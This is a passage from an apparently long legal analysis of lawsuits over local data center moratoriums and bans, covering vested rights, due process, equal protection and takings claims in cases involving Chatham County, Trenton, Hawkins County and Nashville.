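Counties that act before any developer is ready to build have similar difficulty showing that a threat is immediate. A county with no permits about to be issued has time to change its zoning the ordinary way. Mendocino County's supervisors began work in July on a pause that The Mendocino Voice (2026) described as "just in case", to study effects on water, power, noise and neighbors. By September 2 they had adopted a 45-day moratorium and scheduled an October 6 hearing on extending it (Cox, 2026).

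## Whether the developer had already earned a right to build

Judge Jones set aside Imperial County's moratorium without deciding which zoning rules apply to the company's pending applications. That depends on whether the company has a vested right. A developer with a vested right can finish a project under the old rules even if the new ones are valid. To establish that right, the developer must prove that the project was far enough along when the rules changed, but not that officials lacked the power to adopt the new rules or skipped a step in doing so.

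### When a right vests

Landowners generally have no right to expect zoning to stay the same. Courts and legislatures make an exception for projects under way because a company with a permit will reasonably spend money relying on it, and a half-built data center is worth little. But a protected project can run for decades under standards that the locality now considers too weak.

States differ on when a project becomes protected from later rule changes. In Washington State, protection begins with a complete building permit application, and a Texas statute also ties protection to the application. Pennsylvania protects many pending applications, which is why Bethlehem reviewed its data center under the old zoning. North Carolina's main protection begins once a developer has a permit. The traditional rule, which many states still follow, requires both a permit and substantial spending or construction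 in good-faith reliance on it.

California applies the traditional rule strictly. In 1976 its Supreme Court ruled against Avco Community Developers, which had spent more than $2 million on drains, streets and similar work for a coastal development but had no building permit. That precedent is a problem for Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, which says it spent more than $5 million relying on written confirmations of the zoning.

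To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose a company plans a data center on land where the code allows one by right:

- **February 2:** The company buys the land. It spends $3 million on engineering by the end of April.
- **April 15:** The planning director confirms in a letter that the zoning allows data centers there.
- **June 1:** The company files a complete application for a building permit.
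- **September 1:** The county issues the permit.
- **November 15:** The company has poured the foundations and spent another $10 million.

The table shows whether the project would be safe from a moratorium adopted on each of four dates.

| State's rule | May 1 | July 1 | October 1 | December 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete application | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
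| Permit plus substantial spending or construction | No | No | Depends on the work done in September | Yes |

On May 1 the company has an official letter and a large engineering bill, but none of the rules protects it. The company would need to persuade a court that the letter was a permit, one of ECO TIP West's arguments in North Carolina.

The October 1 result under the traditional rule is uncertain because "substantial" has no fixed meaning. Some courts compare the spending with the project's total cost, while others ask whether the amount is large in itself. Money that a developer spends after learning that a change is coming may not count, because it looks like an attempt to avoid the new rule. A permit that officials had no authority to issue usually doesn't protect the developer.

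Approvals also become harder to challenge as they get older. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 a Pennsylvania judge threw out residents' appeals against approvals from 2018 and 2024 for a data center in East Whiteland Township. The judge called at least one of the appeals frivolous and far too late.

### Chatham County's letter

ECO TIP West's site is in the Moncure Megasite, an area southwest of Raleigh that Chatham County rezoned for heavy industry in June 2018 to attract large employers. The company planned a 750 MW data center there, partly for cryptocurrency mining. Most of what follows comes from ECO TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), which gives the company's side of the dispute.

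In September 2025 the utility Duke Energy asked for proof that the zoning allowed the project. The company's lawyer told the county attorney on October 29 that the project would lose its place in Duke's queue without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon. In a document issued the same day, the county said that data processing needed a special use permit unless the site had public water and sewer service, in which case it was allowed by right. The local water utility confirmed on October 30 that it could serve the site, and the planning director then issued an addendum stating that the use was allowed by right.

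The company calls this document a zoning permit. It has a permit number, but its title is "Zoning Interpretation", and the company requested it to satisfy a utility.

On January 20, 2026, the commissioners added a data center moratorium to their agenda at the start of a meeting. The county manager told them that legal trouble was likely only if a moratorium would affect active applications or projects, and said, "We don't have that presently." ECO TIP West says the county manager knew otherwise, because its own manager had called him about the project in October. Both statements could be partly true, since a company can have a project without an application.

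The manager suggested a pause of six to eight months, but the commissioners wanted a year. At the public hearing on February 11, the company told them it had spent more than $11.3 million and asked them to recognize that its project was exempt. They adopted the moratorium unanimously without discussing the request.

The county has said little in public about why the project was not exempt. Its attorney wrote on March 17 that the planning department had reviewed the company's evidence and "determined" that the moratorium applied, but gave no reasons. Chatham County's *Data Center Moratorium* page defends the pause in general, as time to study water, energy, noise and pollution before any project gets a permit. That is a good reason for a moratorium, but it doesn't explain why the moratorium should cover a project the county had already called a use by right.

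### What North Carolina law protects

ECO TIP West sued in state court on April 23. It relied on four statutes, which together cover most of the stages in the table above:

- **The moratorium statute** exempts projects with a valid building permit. It also exempts development on which the owner has already spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on an earlier valid approval. Neither exemption applies if there is an imminent threat to public health or safety.
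- **The vested rights statute** says that new land use rules don't apply, without the owner's consent, to a use that already has a development permit. The owner need not have spent anything.
- **The permit choice statute** lets an applicant choose between the old and new rules if they change while its application is pending.
- **The down-zoning statute** stops a county from reducing the uses allowed on a property without the owner's written consent.

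The vested rights claim would have protected the project from October 2025, however little the company had spent. But the law defines a development permit as a written approval "required prior to commencing development." The county could argue that the October letter wasn't required to build and only explained the existing zoning. The company argued that the definition expressly includes zoning permits, and that the letter became binding when nobody appealed it within 30 days.

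The spending exemption depended less on the letter. The company listed 21 earlier approvals from state and local agencies for demolition, grading, stormwater, water and sewer lines, and other work. It also attached invoices totaling $11,313,768. State law counts demolition and grading as development, which helps the company.

The timing of the 21 approvals weakens ECO TIP West's case. They all date from January 2022 to June 2023, well before Duke finished studying the data center's power needs in January 2025. The company describes the site as an industrial park created to attract developers, and its lawyer referred in an October 2025 email to a "purchaser" who needed the zoning letter. The county could argue that much of the money went toward preparing the land for any large industrial buyer. The company says it has been working on the data center since 2022.

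The permit choice claim looks weaker. ECO TIP West filed its site plan with the county's Appearance Commission at 3:09 p.m. on the day of the vote. The company says staff told it this review was mandatory, but it also says the zoning ordinance doesn't require the review and the commission couldn't reject the plan. That makes it harder to call the filing a permit application. Under the moratorium statute, an applicant who files before a pause gets its choice of rules "when permit processing resumes," which suggests it must wait for the pause to end. The company argued that it could choose immediately.

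ECO TIP West also tried to have the whole moratorium declared void. State law requires a moratorium to include written statements about the problem, the alternatives considered, the approvals it covers, its length and the planned work. In its ordinance, Chatham County said only that it had "looked at alternative solutions" and found none. This is a defect because the statute requires the county to say which alternatives it considered and why they were inadequate.

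The company also argues, much less convincingly, that the county mistakenly imposed the moratorium on the approval of new zoning regulations instead of on development approvals. In the sentence the company quotes, the moratorium expires by February 11, 2027, "or on approval of new zoning regulation[s]," which most naturally means that the pause ends early if the county approves its new rules.

The down-zoning claim could matter to more landowners than the other claims. If a North Carolina county needs the owner's consent to remove data centers from a property's allowed uses, it may not be able to adopt some of the rules that its moratorium is supposed to give it time to write. A county could still argue that noise limits or setbacks only regulate how data centers operate and still allow them on the property.

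### The September ruling

In September 2026 a state judge ruled for the developer, ECO TIP West. Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* describes the result both as an exemption for the developer and as a rejection of the moratorium. An exemption helps only ECO TIP West, whereas voiding the moratorium would let any developer apply.

The ruling probably spares only this project. A list of local moratoriums from the public radio station WFAE (2026) still showed Chatham's running until February 2027. It also includes a six-month pause in Raleigh ending April 6, 2027, so WFAE must have updated at least part of the list in October 2026 or later. WFAE might have missed the ruling, but the list and the word "exempts" are both consistent with a moratorium that still applies to everyone else.

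It is unclear which of the company's arguments persuaded the judge. The spending exemption would be the simplest basis, because the judge could apply it without deciding that the October letter was a permit or that the ordinance was defective. If the judge relied on the permit choice statute, the county would owe the company's reasonable attorney's fees. Under the company's other arguments, the judge would have to award fees only if the county had violated an unambiguous limit on its authority. No appeal appears to have been reported by early December.

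Even with the exemption, the company still needs permits for the buildings, and Duke expects to have power for the project between 2028 and 2030. A one-year pause might not have delayed the opening by a full year, but it could have scared off a buyer or a lender.

Taylor (2026), in *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, reports that county leaders joined activists in late October in calling for a statewide moratorium, and that organizers said Chatham was the sixth county to do so. The legislature could rewrite the permit statutes that local governments have to follow, but it would still have to respect state and federal constitutional rights.

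Another North Carolina county, Forsyth, rejected a moratorium around the end of September after its attorney warned of possible legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). The Chatham ruling may have contributed to that warning, though the state's statutes alone would justify some caution.

### Prologis and the Trenton ban

Prologis has obtained more approvals for its project in Trenton, Ohio. After amending its zoning code to allow data centers, the city began approving plans in September 2025 and issued a zoning certificate on December 16. In March 2026 the planning commission unanimously approved a site plan for an 880,000-square-foot building, according to Manoj (2026), in *Trenton Planning Commission Unanimously Approves Site Plan for Prologis Data Center*. Prologis's local company had spent $38 million by August, according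 to court filings cited by Beasley (2026), in *Court allows construction company to argue for data center*. By November the company said it had spent more than $42 million, according to Giella.

On November 3, about 80% of voters approved the charter amendment, Issue 17. Its 25 MW limit is a tenth of the project's planned demand, so Prologis could not comply by trimming the design. Two days later, it was still unclear whether the limit applied to the project (Shakur, 2026, *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger*).

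In a November 12 federal court filing, Prologis argues that the amendment is unconstitutional and that Ohio law protects a developer who receives valid permits and spends heavily in reliance on them. The Ohio Supreme Court held in *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960) that a city could not refuse a building permit because of a zoning change made after the owner filed an application that complied with the existing rules. If that principle also applies to a charter amendment, Prologis has a strong case even without counting the $42 million.

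Prologis is probably exaggerating when it calls the project "substantially constructed." Large data centers commonly cost around $10 million per MW to build, excluding the computer chips, so a 250 MW center might cost $2.5 billion. The $42 million Prologis has spent would be less than 2% of that. The small share would matter most to a court that compares spending with the full cost, but $42 million is still a lot to lose because of a vote held almost a year after the city issued a certificate.

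Prologis was still building on November 16, according to Knobel (2026), in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*. Money it spends now will add little to its vested rights claim because it knows about the ban. But stopping would cause losses and might look like an admission that the ban applies.

Nissley (2026) reported in *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* that lawyers for Trenton taxpayers dispute that the earlier approvals protect the project. Some of the residents' objections are about how the city gave those approvals. Lorie Blankenship, who runs a local group opposing the project, accuses officials of a lack of transparency and says residents should have vetted and approved the data center. That is a reasonable political complaint, but a valid permit remains valid even if residents would have voted against it. They would need to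 show a legal defect in the approvals, and the resident who appealed the site plan lost in June.

The residents also doubt that the city will defend their ban. On November 19 they asked to join the lawsuit, arguing that Trenton and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*, 2026). Their suspicion is understandable, since the city approved the project and later rejected the petition for the ballot measure. The petitioners had to sue (DeLancey, *'They are afraid'*, 2026). The dispute was over whether they needed 128 signatures or about 820, and the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously sided with them (Direct Message News, *The Ohio Supreme Court just ordered Trenton to put a citizen data*, 2026).

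The city says it will defend the suit. But if it loses or settles, the residents could have trouble appealing unless the court has let them join as a party. Prologis's local company made a similar argument in August, when it persuaded the Ohio Supreme Court to let it join the ballot case to protect its investment. The residents' request to join is the latest reported step, and no ruling on the ban appears to have been reported by early December.

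The judge may be able to avoid the constitutional question. *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* (Knobel, 2026) describes the measure as a limit on new data centers. If the judge reads it as covering only projects that begin after the vote, Prologis could finish its building and the limit would still apply to later developers.

### Developers who have not applied

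A vested rights claim doesn't help a company that is still choosing a site or negotiating with landowners, and it may not help one that has spent a lot on studies. RCM Hill had land contracts, power studies and a letter from the county judge, but no building permit, because Hill County didn't require one. A developer in this position has to challenge the moratorium itself.

Developers also need to be clear about what right they claim. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a challenge to a moratorium partly because the developer described its property interest inconsistently, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can refile.

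WilmerHale advises companies to obtain key permits and document what they spend in reliance on them, in case the rules change. This advice is sensible for each developer, but it encourages the race to file that local governments cite as a reason for moratoriums. Chatham's commissioners voted 22 days after their first public discussion, and ECO TIP West filed a site plan on the afternoon of the vote. A county that gave developers more time might have received several more applications.

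A vested right protects only the project that earned it. If Prologis later wanted a second building or a much larger power supply, it would probably need new approvals under the current rules. A protected developer may still be better off if the moratorium survives. Until Chatham County's moratorium expires in February 2027, ECO TIP West could be the only company able to move ahead with a large data center there.

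## Whether bans violate due process or equal protection

A developer without a vested right can still argue that a ban is unconstitutional. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states and local governments to take property without due process of law or to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Developers claim under it that officials gave them no proper notice or hearing (procedural due process), that the ban is arbitrary (substantive due process), or that it treats them worse than similar businesses without an adequate reason (equal protection).

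Developers bring these claims under Section 1983, which lets them sue in federal court and usually recover attorney's fees if they win. RCM Hill made due process claims against Hill County, but the case settled before a judge considered them. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have defeated a data center ban or moratorium on any of the three grounds. Two suits in Tennessee, against Hawkins County and Nashville, show why these claims are hard to win.

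### What a developer has to prove

A procedural due process claim starts with a property interest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that a person needs a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to a benefit, not just a hope of receiving it. Land ownership is a property interest, but wanting a permit usually isn't enough if officials are free to refuse it. An applicant who meets every written standard for a use by right has a much better claim.

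The developer must also show that officials owed it a hearing. Officials usually owe one when they decide about a single property, but not when they pass a general law. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in two cases about Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), it required a hearing for landowners whom the city had charged individually for paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it required no hearing when state officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40%. People who dislike such a broad rule can vote out the officials who made it. A countywide ban looks more like the valuation increase than the paving charge, even if one project prompted it.

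Substantive due process protects against arbitrary laws even when officials follow proper procedure. Courts generally uphold legislation, including zoning, if it could rationally serve health, safety or welfare. For decisions about a single applicant, many courts require the applicant to show that officials' conduct "shocks the conscience", the test the Supreme Court used for executive officials in *County of Sacramento v. Lewis* (1998).

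Conduct in land use disputes is rarely shocking enough to violate due process. In *EJS Properties v. City of Toledo* (2012), a councilman allegedly asked for a $100,000 donation to a local retirement fund before a rezoning vote. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three nearby states, still ruled against the developer.

*Nectow v. City of Cambridge* (1928) is more useful to developers. The Supreme Court barred Cambridge from applying residential zoning to a strip of land near industrial buildings because doing so would not promote public health or safety. A ruling like that exempts only the property at issue from the law.

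Courts normally apply rational-basis review to equal protection claims by businesses. Under this standard, a judge upholds the law if any legitimate reason could support it, even if officials had a different reason in mind and had no evidence for either. A developer therefore can't win just by showing that the council studied data centers poorly.

A single person or company can bring an equal protection claim as a "class of one". In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot easement from Grace Olech to connect her home to its water supply, but had asked other owners for only 15 feet. Olech said this was revenge for an earlier lawsuit, a claim similar to the retaliation claim against the City of Imperial. The Supreme Court let her case proceed because she alleged that the village had intentionally treated her differently from people in a similar position,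 with no rational basis.

Finding someone in a similar position is harder for a data center developer than for a homeowner who needs water. Even convincing a jury may not be enough. In 2012 the Sixth Circuit threw out a $3.6 million verdict for landowners in Frankenmuth, Michigan, and ordered a new trial. The city had capped the size of stores after learning of plans for a Walmart. Chattanooga, Tennessee, defeated a class-of-one claim and both kinds of due process claim without a trial in a dispute over a parcel that neighbors didn't want developed, according to a case summary by the legal research company Midpage.

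### A bitcoin mine in a county without zoning

ExoticRidge Crypto Company runs two small bitcoin mines in Kentucky. It wanted to build an 8 MW mine in Bulls Gap, a farming community in Hawkins County, Tennessee, according to WUOT's *Conservative think tank calls local data center ban ‘unconstitutional’* (2026). A bitcoin mine is a data center whose computers solve puzzles to verify transactions and earn new bitcoin. The Bulls Gap mine would use about a thirtieth as much power as Prologis's project in Trenton.

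A plant on the site separates natural gas liquids into products such as propane and butane, and burns off surplus ethane through a 45-foot flare. The plant's owner approached ExoticRidge about using the ethane to generate electricity. The mine would run on that electricity and take nothing from the grid. The company also says the mine would need no new roads or water service, and that it hopes to eventually eliminate the flare, which WUOT reports had disrupted life in the town for more than a year.

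Hawkins County has no countywide zoning and issues no building permits. It calls itself a "Constitutional Sanctuary", and in September 2023 its commission resolved never to adopt the County Powers Act, a state law that lets counties without zoning regulate some land uses. ExoticRidge received two generators in May 2025 and applied to the state for an air permit. A newspaper reported on the project on September 10, and residents began demanding that the commission stop it.

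ExoticRidge's *Complaint* (2026) quotes officials' emails from the days that followed. On September 16, Mayor Mark DeWitte told colleagues he had remembered that the commission had "technically already passed" the County Powers Act, which it did in 2012. He wrote that the Act was the only way he could think of to keep the mine out. Six days later, he added that he had been keeping it in his "back pocket" until the right moment.

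On the afternoon of September 22, three commissioners toured the site. One of them, Robbie Palmer, sent DeWitte a draft ban the same day, but the company says none of the three mentioned it. That evening the commission voted 10-2 to ban all data centers and cryptocurrency mines in the county, with no exceptions or permits. Palmer said he had no reason to worry about ExoticRidge, but that officials "don't know who else might come in here."

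DeWitte wrote in October that the ban would "not hold up in court", and in December that it was "totally unconstitutional". He and the county attorney negotiated a settlement that would have let the mine open, but on February 23, 2026, no commissioner seconded the motion to approve it. Residents applauded, according to SuperTalk 92.9's *Hawkins County may be headed for litigation from ExoticRidge crypto company*.

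ExoticRidge sued in federal court on March 31, asking the court to block the ban, at least for its own project, and to award damages. The company estimated its lost profits at about $120,000 a month since the ban, which would total roughly $1.7 million by early December. Some of that is doubtful because the state didn't issue the company's construction permit until January 7, more than three months after the ban.

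### Ten minutes' notice

The Beacon Center of Tennessee, a free-market think tank, represents ExoticRidge. Its case summary, *ExoticRidge v. Hawkins County* (2026), says the company got only ten minutes' notice that the commission would consider a ban. The complaint says it got about 15 minutes' notice, in a phone call to the chief executive, Will Daugherty. The published agenda did not mention a ban. Even 15 minutes is too short to prepare a response to a measure that would end a project.

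In its federal due process count, ExoticRidge mostly argues that the ban is arbitrary. It develops the lack of notice only under state law. This was probably sensible, because the resolution covers the whole county and every company that might build a data center there. ExoticRidge could have argued that the commission was really deciding about one project, and the mayor's emails support that. The county attorney also told commissioners that the ban was suspect because it was "picking out" one operation. But Palmer's remark about who else might come suggests that at least one commissioner wanted a general rule.

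The state-law claim is simpler. Tennessee's Open Meetings Act requires a local body to publish its agenda at least 48 hours before a regular meeting and to describe what it will consider. If the complaint is accurate, Hawkins County did not do this. But the county could fix this mistake, like most procedural ones, by voting again.

### The County Powers Act, and zoning under another name

A Tennessee county must go through a planning commission, adopt a plan, publish notice and hold a hearing before it can zone. The County Powers Act gives counties without zoning a quicker route. The county commission can vote by a two-thirds majority to take on certain city powers, including those to regulate businesses that harm health, safety or welfare and to limit where potential nuisances may operate.

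The company's account of who knew about the Act's 2012 adoption is slightly inconsistent. The Beacon Center says the commissioners did not know about it when they promised in 2023 never to adopt the Act. According to the complaint, ExoticRidge and much of the public did not know. Both could be true of most people, but not of DeWitte, who by his own account had been saving the Act for later.

It is harder to say whether the 2023 promise canceled the 2012 adoption. ExoticRidge can argue that it did, because a vote never to use a power is inconsistent with keeping it. The county can argue that the commission never repealed the 2012 resolution, and that one commission generally can't prevent a later one from legislating. The county's argument seems legally stronger, but it is awkward for a government that had advertised its lack of rules to property owners.

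ExoticRidge also claims a vested right based on the promise. It says it relied on the county's policy when it bought equipment and signed fuel contracts, and that it could not have obtained a building permit because the county did not issue them. It also argues that the mine falls under a state law that protects existing businesses from new zoning. This last argument looks weak because the mine was not operating when the commission banned it.

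The company's more important state-law argument is that the ban was really a zoning measure. The company cites a February 2026 Tennessee Supreme Court decision, *Tinsley Properties v. Grundy County*, for the rule that a local government cannot avoid the safeguards in the zoning laws by "labeling a zoning act a mere exercise of police power." The court took that language from an older case in which Knoxville had held up demolition permits while it considered protecting a historic house. The court in that case looked at how the ordinance affected the owner's use of the property, not at what the city called it.

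A complete ban on a use has a large effect on a property. It also applies no matter how quiet the data center is, which makes it look more like a land-use rule than a nuisance rule. But unlike zoning, the ban does not divide the county into districts or set out a general plan. And if every restriction on where a business may operate were zoning, the County Powers Act would have little effect. The Beacon Center itself describes the Act as an exception that lets counties regulate land use without the usual procedural safeguards, which nearly concedes the county's point.

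A noise limit would have been easier for Hawkins County to defend, because it is plainly a nuisance rule and would have applied to any industry. DeWitte told reporters three days before the vote that the county had nothing in place to regulate noise, but the county could have written such a rule under the Act.

A federal judge who rejects ExoticRidge's federal claims may decline to rule on its state-law claims. The company would then have to refile those claims in state court, even if they are its stronger arguments.

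### Whether the county singled out one industry

ExoticRidge names several operations that Hawkins County still allows: a glass factory, an explosives factory, a 452-acre silica mine and a set of generators that the Holston Electric Cooperative is building in Bulls Gap. The generators are the best comparison because, according to the complaint, they are similar to ExoticRidge's, will run continuously and will burn ethane from the same plant. If generator noise is the reason for the ban, it is hard to see why the county would allow it from the cooperative.

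The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985). Cleburne, Texas, required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, but not for nursing homes or apartment buildings. The city's stated worries, such as crowding, applied equally to the buildings it allowed, so the Court concluded that the requirement rested on prejudice.

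Businesses occasionally win on these grounds too. In 2002 the Sixth Circuit struck down a Tennessee rule allowing only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets, because its only real purpose was to protect the directors from competition.

The county can reply that a government may address one problem at a time. In *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on most advertising on trucks, even though the city let truck owners advertise their own businesses and left other distractions alone. *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) confirmed that a legislature may go "one step at a time". Under these cases, Hawkins County does not have to ban explosives factories in order to ban bitcoin mines.

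The mine also differs from the other operations. The electric cooperative supplies power to residents, while the mine would use all its electricity itself. A bitcoin mine has cooling fans as well as generators. According to the ban's text, data centers employ few people, which is a plausible reason to accept noise from a factory but not from a mine. The ban's other stated reason, that data centers use massive amounts of electricity, doesn't fit a project with its own fuel, but a law can survive rational-basis review even if it covers some harmless cases.

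ExoticRidge's claim that it would have no discernible impact is also open to doubt. Several homes and a church are within 1,000 feet of the site, according to Citizen Tribune's *Hawkins County sued over crypto mining ban*. The failed settlement would have fined the company only $50 if noise exceeded 80 decibels for more than 30 minutes in a four-hour period. The Environmental Protection Agency recommends an outdoor limit of 55 decibels, averaged over a full day. A sound at 80 decibels carries about 300 times as much energy as one at 55. The two limits aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods, but a company that expected to be quiet could have offered a much lower limit.

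The county therefore probably has the stronger position on the federal equal protection claim. The officials' emails are embarrassing, but they help ExoticRidge less than they seem to. DeWitte's view that the county "cannot outright ban one industry" is a legal opinion that doesn't bind a court. Palmer had written before the vote that there was "zero literature anywhere" calling bitcoin mining a nuisance to a community, but rational-basis review doesn't require the county to have such literature. The emails would help more if they showed hostility to ExoticRidge itself, but they mostly show officials who had little against the company and were responding to their constituents.

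### The county's defense and its second ban

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit, offered to defend Hawkins County for free, SuperTalk 92.9 reported, and it is now helping with the case. Free representation removes much of the pressure on a small county to settle. Hill County repealed its moratorium eight days after RCM Hill sued, while Hawkins County residents say their commissioners have told them they intend to fight. With nonprofit lawyers on both sides, this case is more likely than most to reach a judgment.

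The center's lawyers advised the commission in June that the county has the power to regulate harmful land uses, but recommended that the commission clarify its action on the ban and its reasons, according to SuperTalk 92.9's *Hawkins County leaders address ongoing data mining center lawsuit*.

On July 27 the commission passed a second resolution against data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with 12 votes in favor and two members absent. Electric 94.9's *Hawkins County commissioners pass resolution to ban data centers* (2026) reported that the new resolution would become invalid if ExoticRidge won its suit, but that depends on how the company wins. The July resolution would probably fail if a judge finds that the Constitution or Tennessee's zoning laws forbid such a ban, but it could stand if the judge finds only that the September 2025 meeting lacked proper notice.

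The second vote may also help the county under the County Powers Act. The July count implies a 14-member commission, so the ten votes in September 2025 were just enough for two-thirds of the full body, and the twelve in July were clearly enough. However, ExoticRidge could still seek damages for the ten months before the July vote. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December.

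### The dismissal of DC Blox's suit against Nashville

A federal judge dismissed DC Blox's Tennessee suit in October. The company had bought about 23 acres next to the Nashville Zoo in July for $23 million. After a public outcry, the Metro Council, which governs the combined city and county, imposed a moratorium until December 1 and adopted zoning rules that do not allow a data center there. Mayor Freddie O'Connell also began trying to acquire the land by eminent domain.

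DC Blox sued in August, saying the city had changed the rules after the company secured the permits it needed, according to the Nashville Banner. In its complaint, the company calls the moratorium "a targeted attack against DC Blox" and says the city kept processing another data center's pending application, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026).

Another data center is a much closer comparison than a glass factory. But a city can rationally let projects already under review continue, so the comparison helps DC Blox only if its application was about as far along.

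The judge refused a preliminary injunction and dismissed the suit, partly because of the inconsistent property interest that Law360 reported. That may sound like a technicality, but the rest of a due process claim depends on what the property interest is. A developer in this position might claim any of several interests:

- **The land itself.** DC Blox owns it, but the moratorium did not take it away, and ownership does not include a right to every possible use.
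- **A permit the city has already issued.** Officials would normally have to give notice and a hearing before revoking it. The company would have to identify the permit and show that the city revoked it or made it useless.
- **A right to have an application judged under the old rules.** This depends on Tennessee's vested rights law and on what the company had filed before the rules changed.

If a complaint shifts from one claimed property interest to another, a judge can't tell what the city took or when it should have held a hearing. ExoticRidge may have a similar problem. Its complaint refers to "its property" and lists generators, contracts and a state permit, but it never says whether the company owns or leases the parcel. The Citizen Tribune reported that ExoticRidge had bought the land, so the omission should be easy to fix.

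Reports differ on how much of DC Blox's suit survived. Akers wrote in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* that the court had "largely dismissed" it. Byrom (2026) wrote in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* that the court had dismissed three of the nine claims and that the company had 21 days to refile them more clearly.

The company's next hearing, set for December 1, was more likely about a revised complaint or a request to reconsider than an appeal. Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) calls it an appeal, but this hearing was before one judge, and federal appeals normally go to three. No result appears to have been reported by early December.

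DC Blox may not have to wait long to bring its constitutional claims. In another developer's suit against Nashville, the Sixth Circuit reversed a dismissal and held that due process and takings claims were ready for federal court, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. The city had refused to process that developer's building permit application in the normal way. But being able to sue early would not give DC Blox a property interest if it lacks one.

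City officials have disagreed about whether DC Blox has a vested right. Zoning administrator Joel Hargis wrote on November 10 that Metro could not apply the new rules to the company's application. He had classified the project as a warehouse, which the site's zoning allows, after receiving floor plans on July 17, before the data center rules existed. Council member Courtney Johnston objected that this would let a developer gain rights with an incomplete application. She said that by that logic, a company could "draw a snowman", call it a site plan and claim vested rights.

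On December 3, the Board of Zoning Appeals ruled that DC Blox could not proceed under the old rules (Montesinos, 2026, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*). Unless a court overturns that decision, the company will struggle to show that it was entitled to a permit. The moratorium expired two days before the ruling, so an order blocking it would no longer help the company. The new zoning still prevents DC Blox from building.

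## Whether a pause or ban requires compensation

Developers seek the largest sums in these lawsuits through takings claims. Under the Fifth Amendment, government may not take private property for public use without "just compensation", and a rule can count as a taking if it burdens the property heavily enough. RCM Hill put Hill County's liability above $100 million. A company that owns land in DeKalb County, Georgia, wants $30 million and says the county misled it for years, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026). Monroe Township, New Jersey, faces a $300 million claim. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have awarded a developer takings damages over a data center ban or moratorium.

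A local government must pay when it takes land by eminent domain. Nashville's Metro Council voted 27-5 in August to let the mayor use eminent domain to pursue the DC Blox site, according to CoStar News' *Nashville uses eminent domain to block data center near zoo* (2026). If the city takes the site, it will owe the market value of land the company had just bought for $23 million. The moratorium, by contrast, left DC Blox with its land and the office buildings on it. Courts require a much stronger showing before they treat such a rule as a taking.

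### The Supreme Court's tests

*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) is the most useful precedent for a developer whose land has become worthless. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later the state barred him from building houses on them. The Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless the state's property or nuisance law already prohibited the use.

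The loss has to be total, however. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), a landowner said wetland rules had cost him about 94% of his property's value. The Court held that *Lucas* did not apply, because he could still build on a part worth $200,000.

Most other cases fall under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal put an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it. The Court found no taking, partly because the station could keep operating profitably as it had for decades. Judges who apply the case weigh three factors:

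- the economic impact of the rule on the owner;
- how far it interferes with "investment-backed expectations", meaning reasonable expectations on which the owner has spent money;
- the character of the government's action. A physical invasion of the land counts more heavily against the government than a rule that adjusts burdens and benefits across a community.

The Court gave no formula for combining these factors, so results are hard to predict, but owners usually lose. In January 2026 the Sixth Circuit rejected a developer's claim over Worthington, Ohio's refusal to approve a rezoning, according to the State Bar of Michigan. That court also hears appeals from Trenton, Urbana, Nashville and Hawkins County.

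A government can owe compensation for a rule even after repealing it. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the county had temporarily banned building in a flood area after a flood destroyed a church's camp there. The US Supreme Court held that if a rule is a taking, the government must pay for the time it was in force. The church received no compensation because a California court later decided that the ban was not a taking.

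In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners combined *Lucas* and *First English* to argue that a 32-month building pause around Lake Tahoe was a total taking for that period because it took all use of their land. The Court disagreed. Land keeps some of its value during a temporary pause because buyers expect the pause to end. A court therefore has to judge a moratorium under *Penn Central*.

The Court added that moratoriums of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". Hill County's pause was to last no more than a year. DeKalb County's repeatedly extended pause could face more skepticism.

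Until *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), property owners had to seek compensation in state court before suing in federal court. The decision let them go straight to federal court, as RCM Hill did 15 days after Hill County's vote.

*Knick* did not change the rule that local officials must reach a final decision about a property before its owner can bring a takings claim. Hill County could have argued that its officials had not reached one, because RCM Hill never asked for a waiver.

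The Sixth Circuit's August 2026 ruling in *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville* gave developers some help by reviving another company's suit against Nashville. *CA6 takings claim ripe when govt kiboshed permit application* (2026) explains that the company did not have to wait for a final decision because the city had frozen its permit application indefinitely. The ruling lets the company pursue compensation but does not establish that the city owes any. It may be less useful against a pause with a fixed end date.

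### The value of the Hill County land

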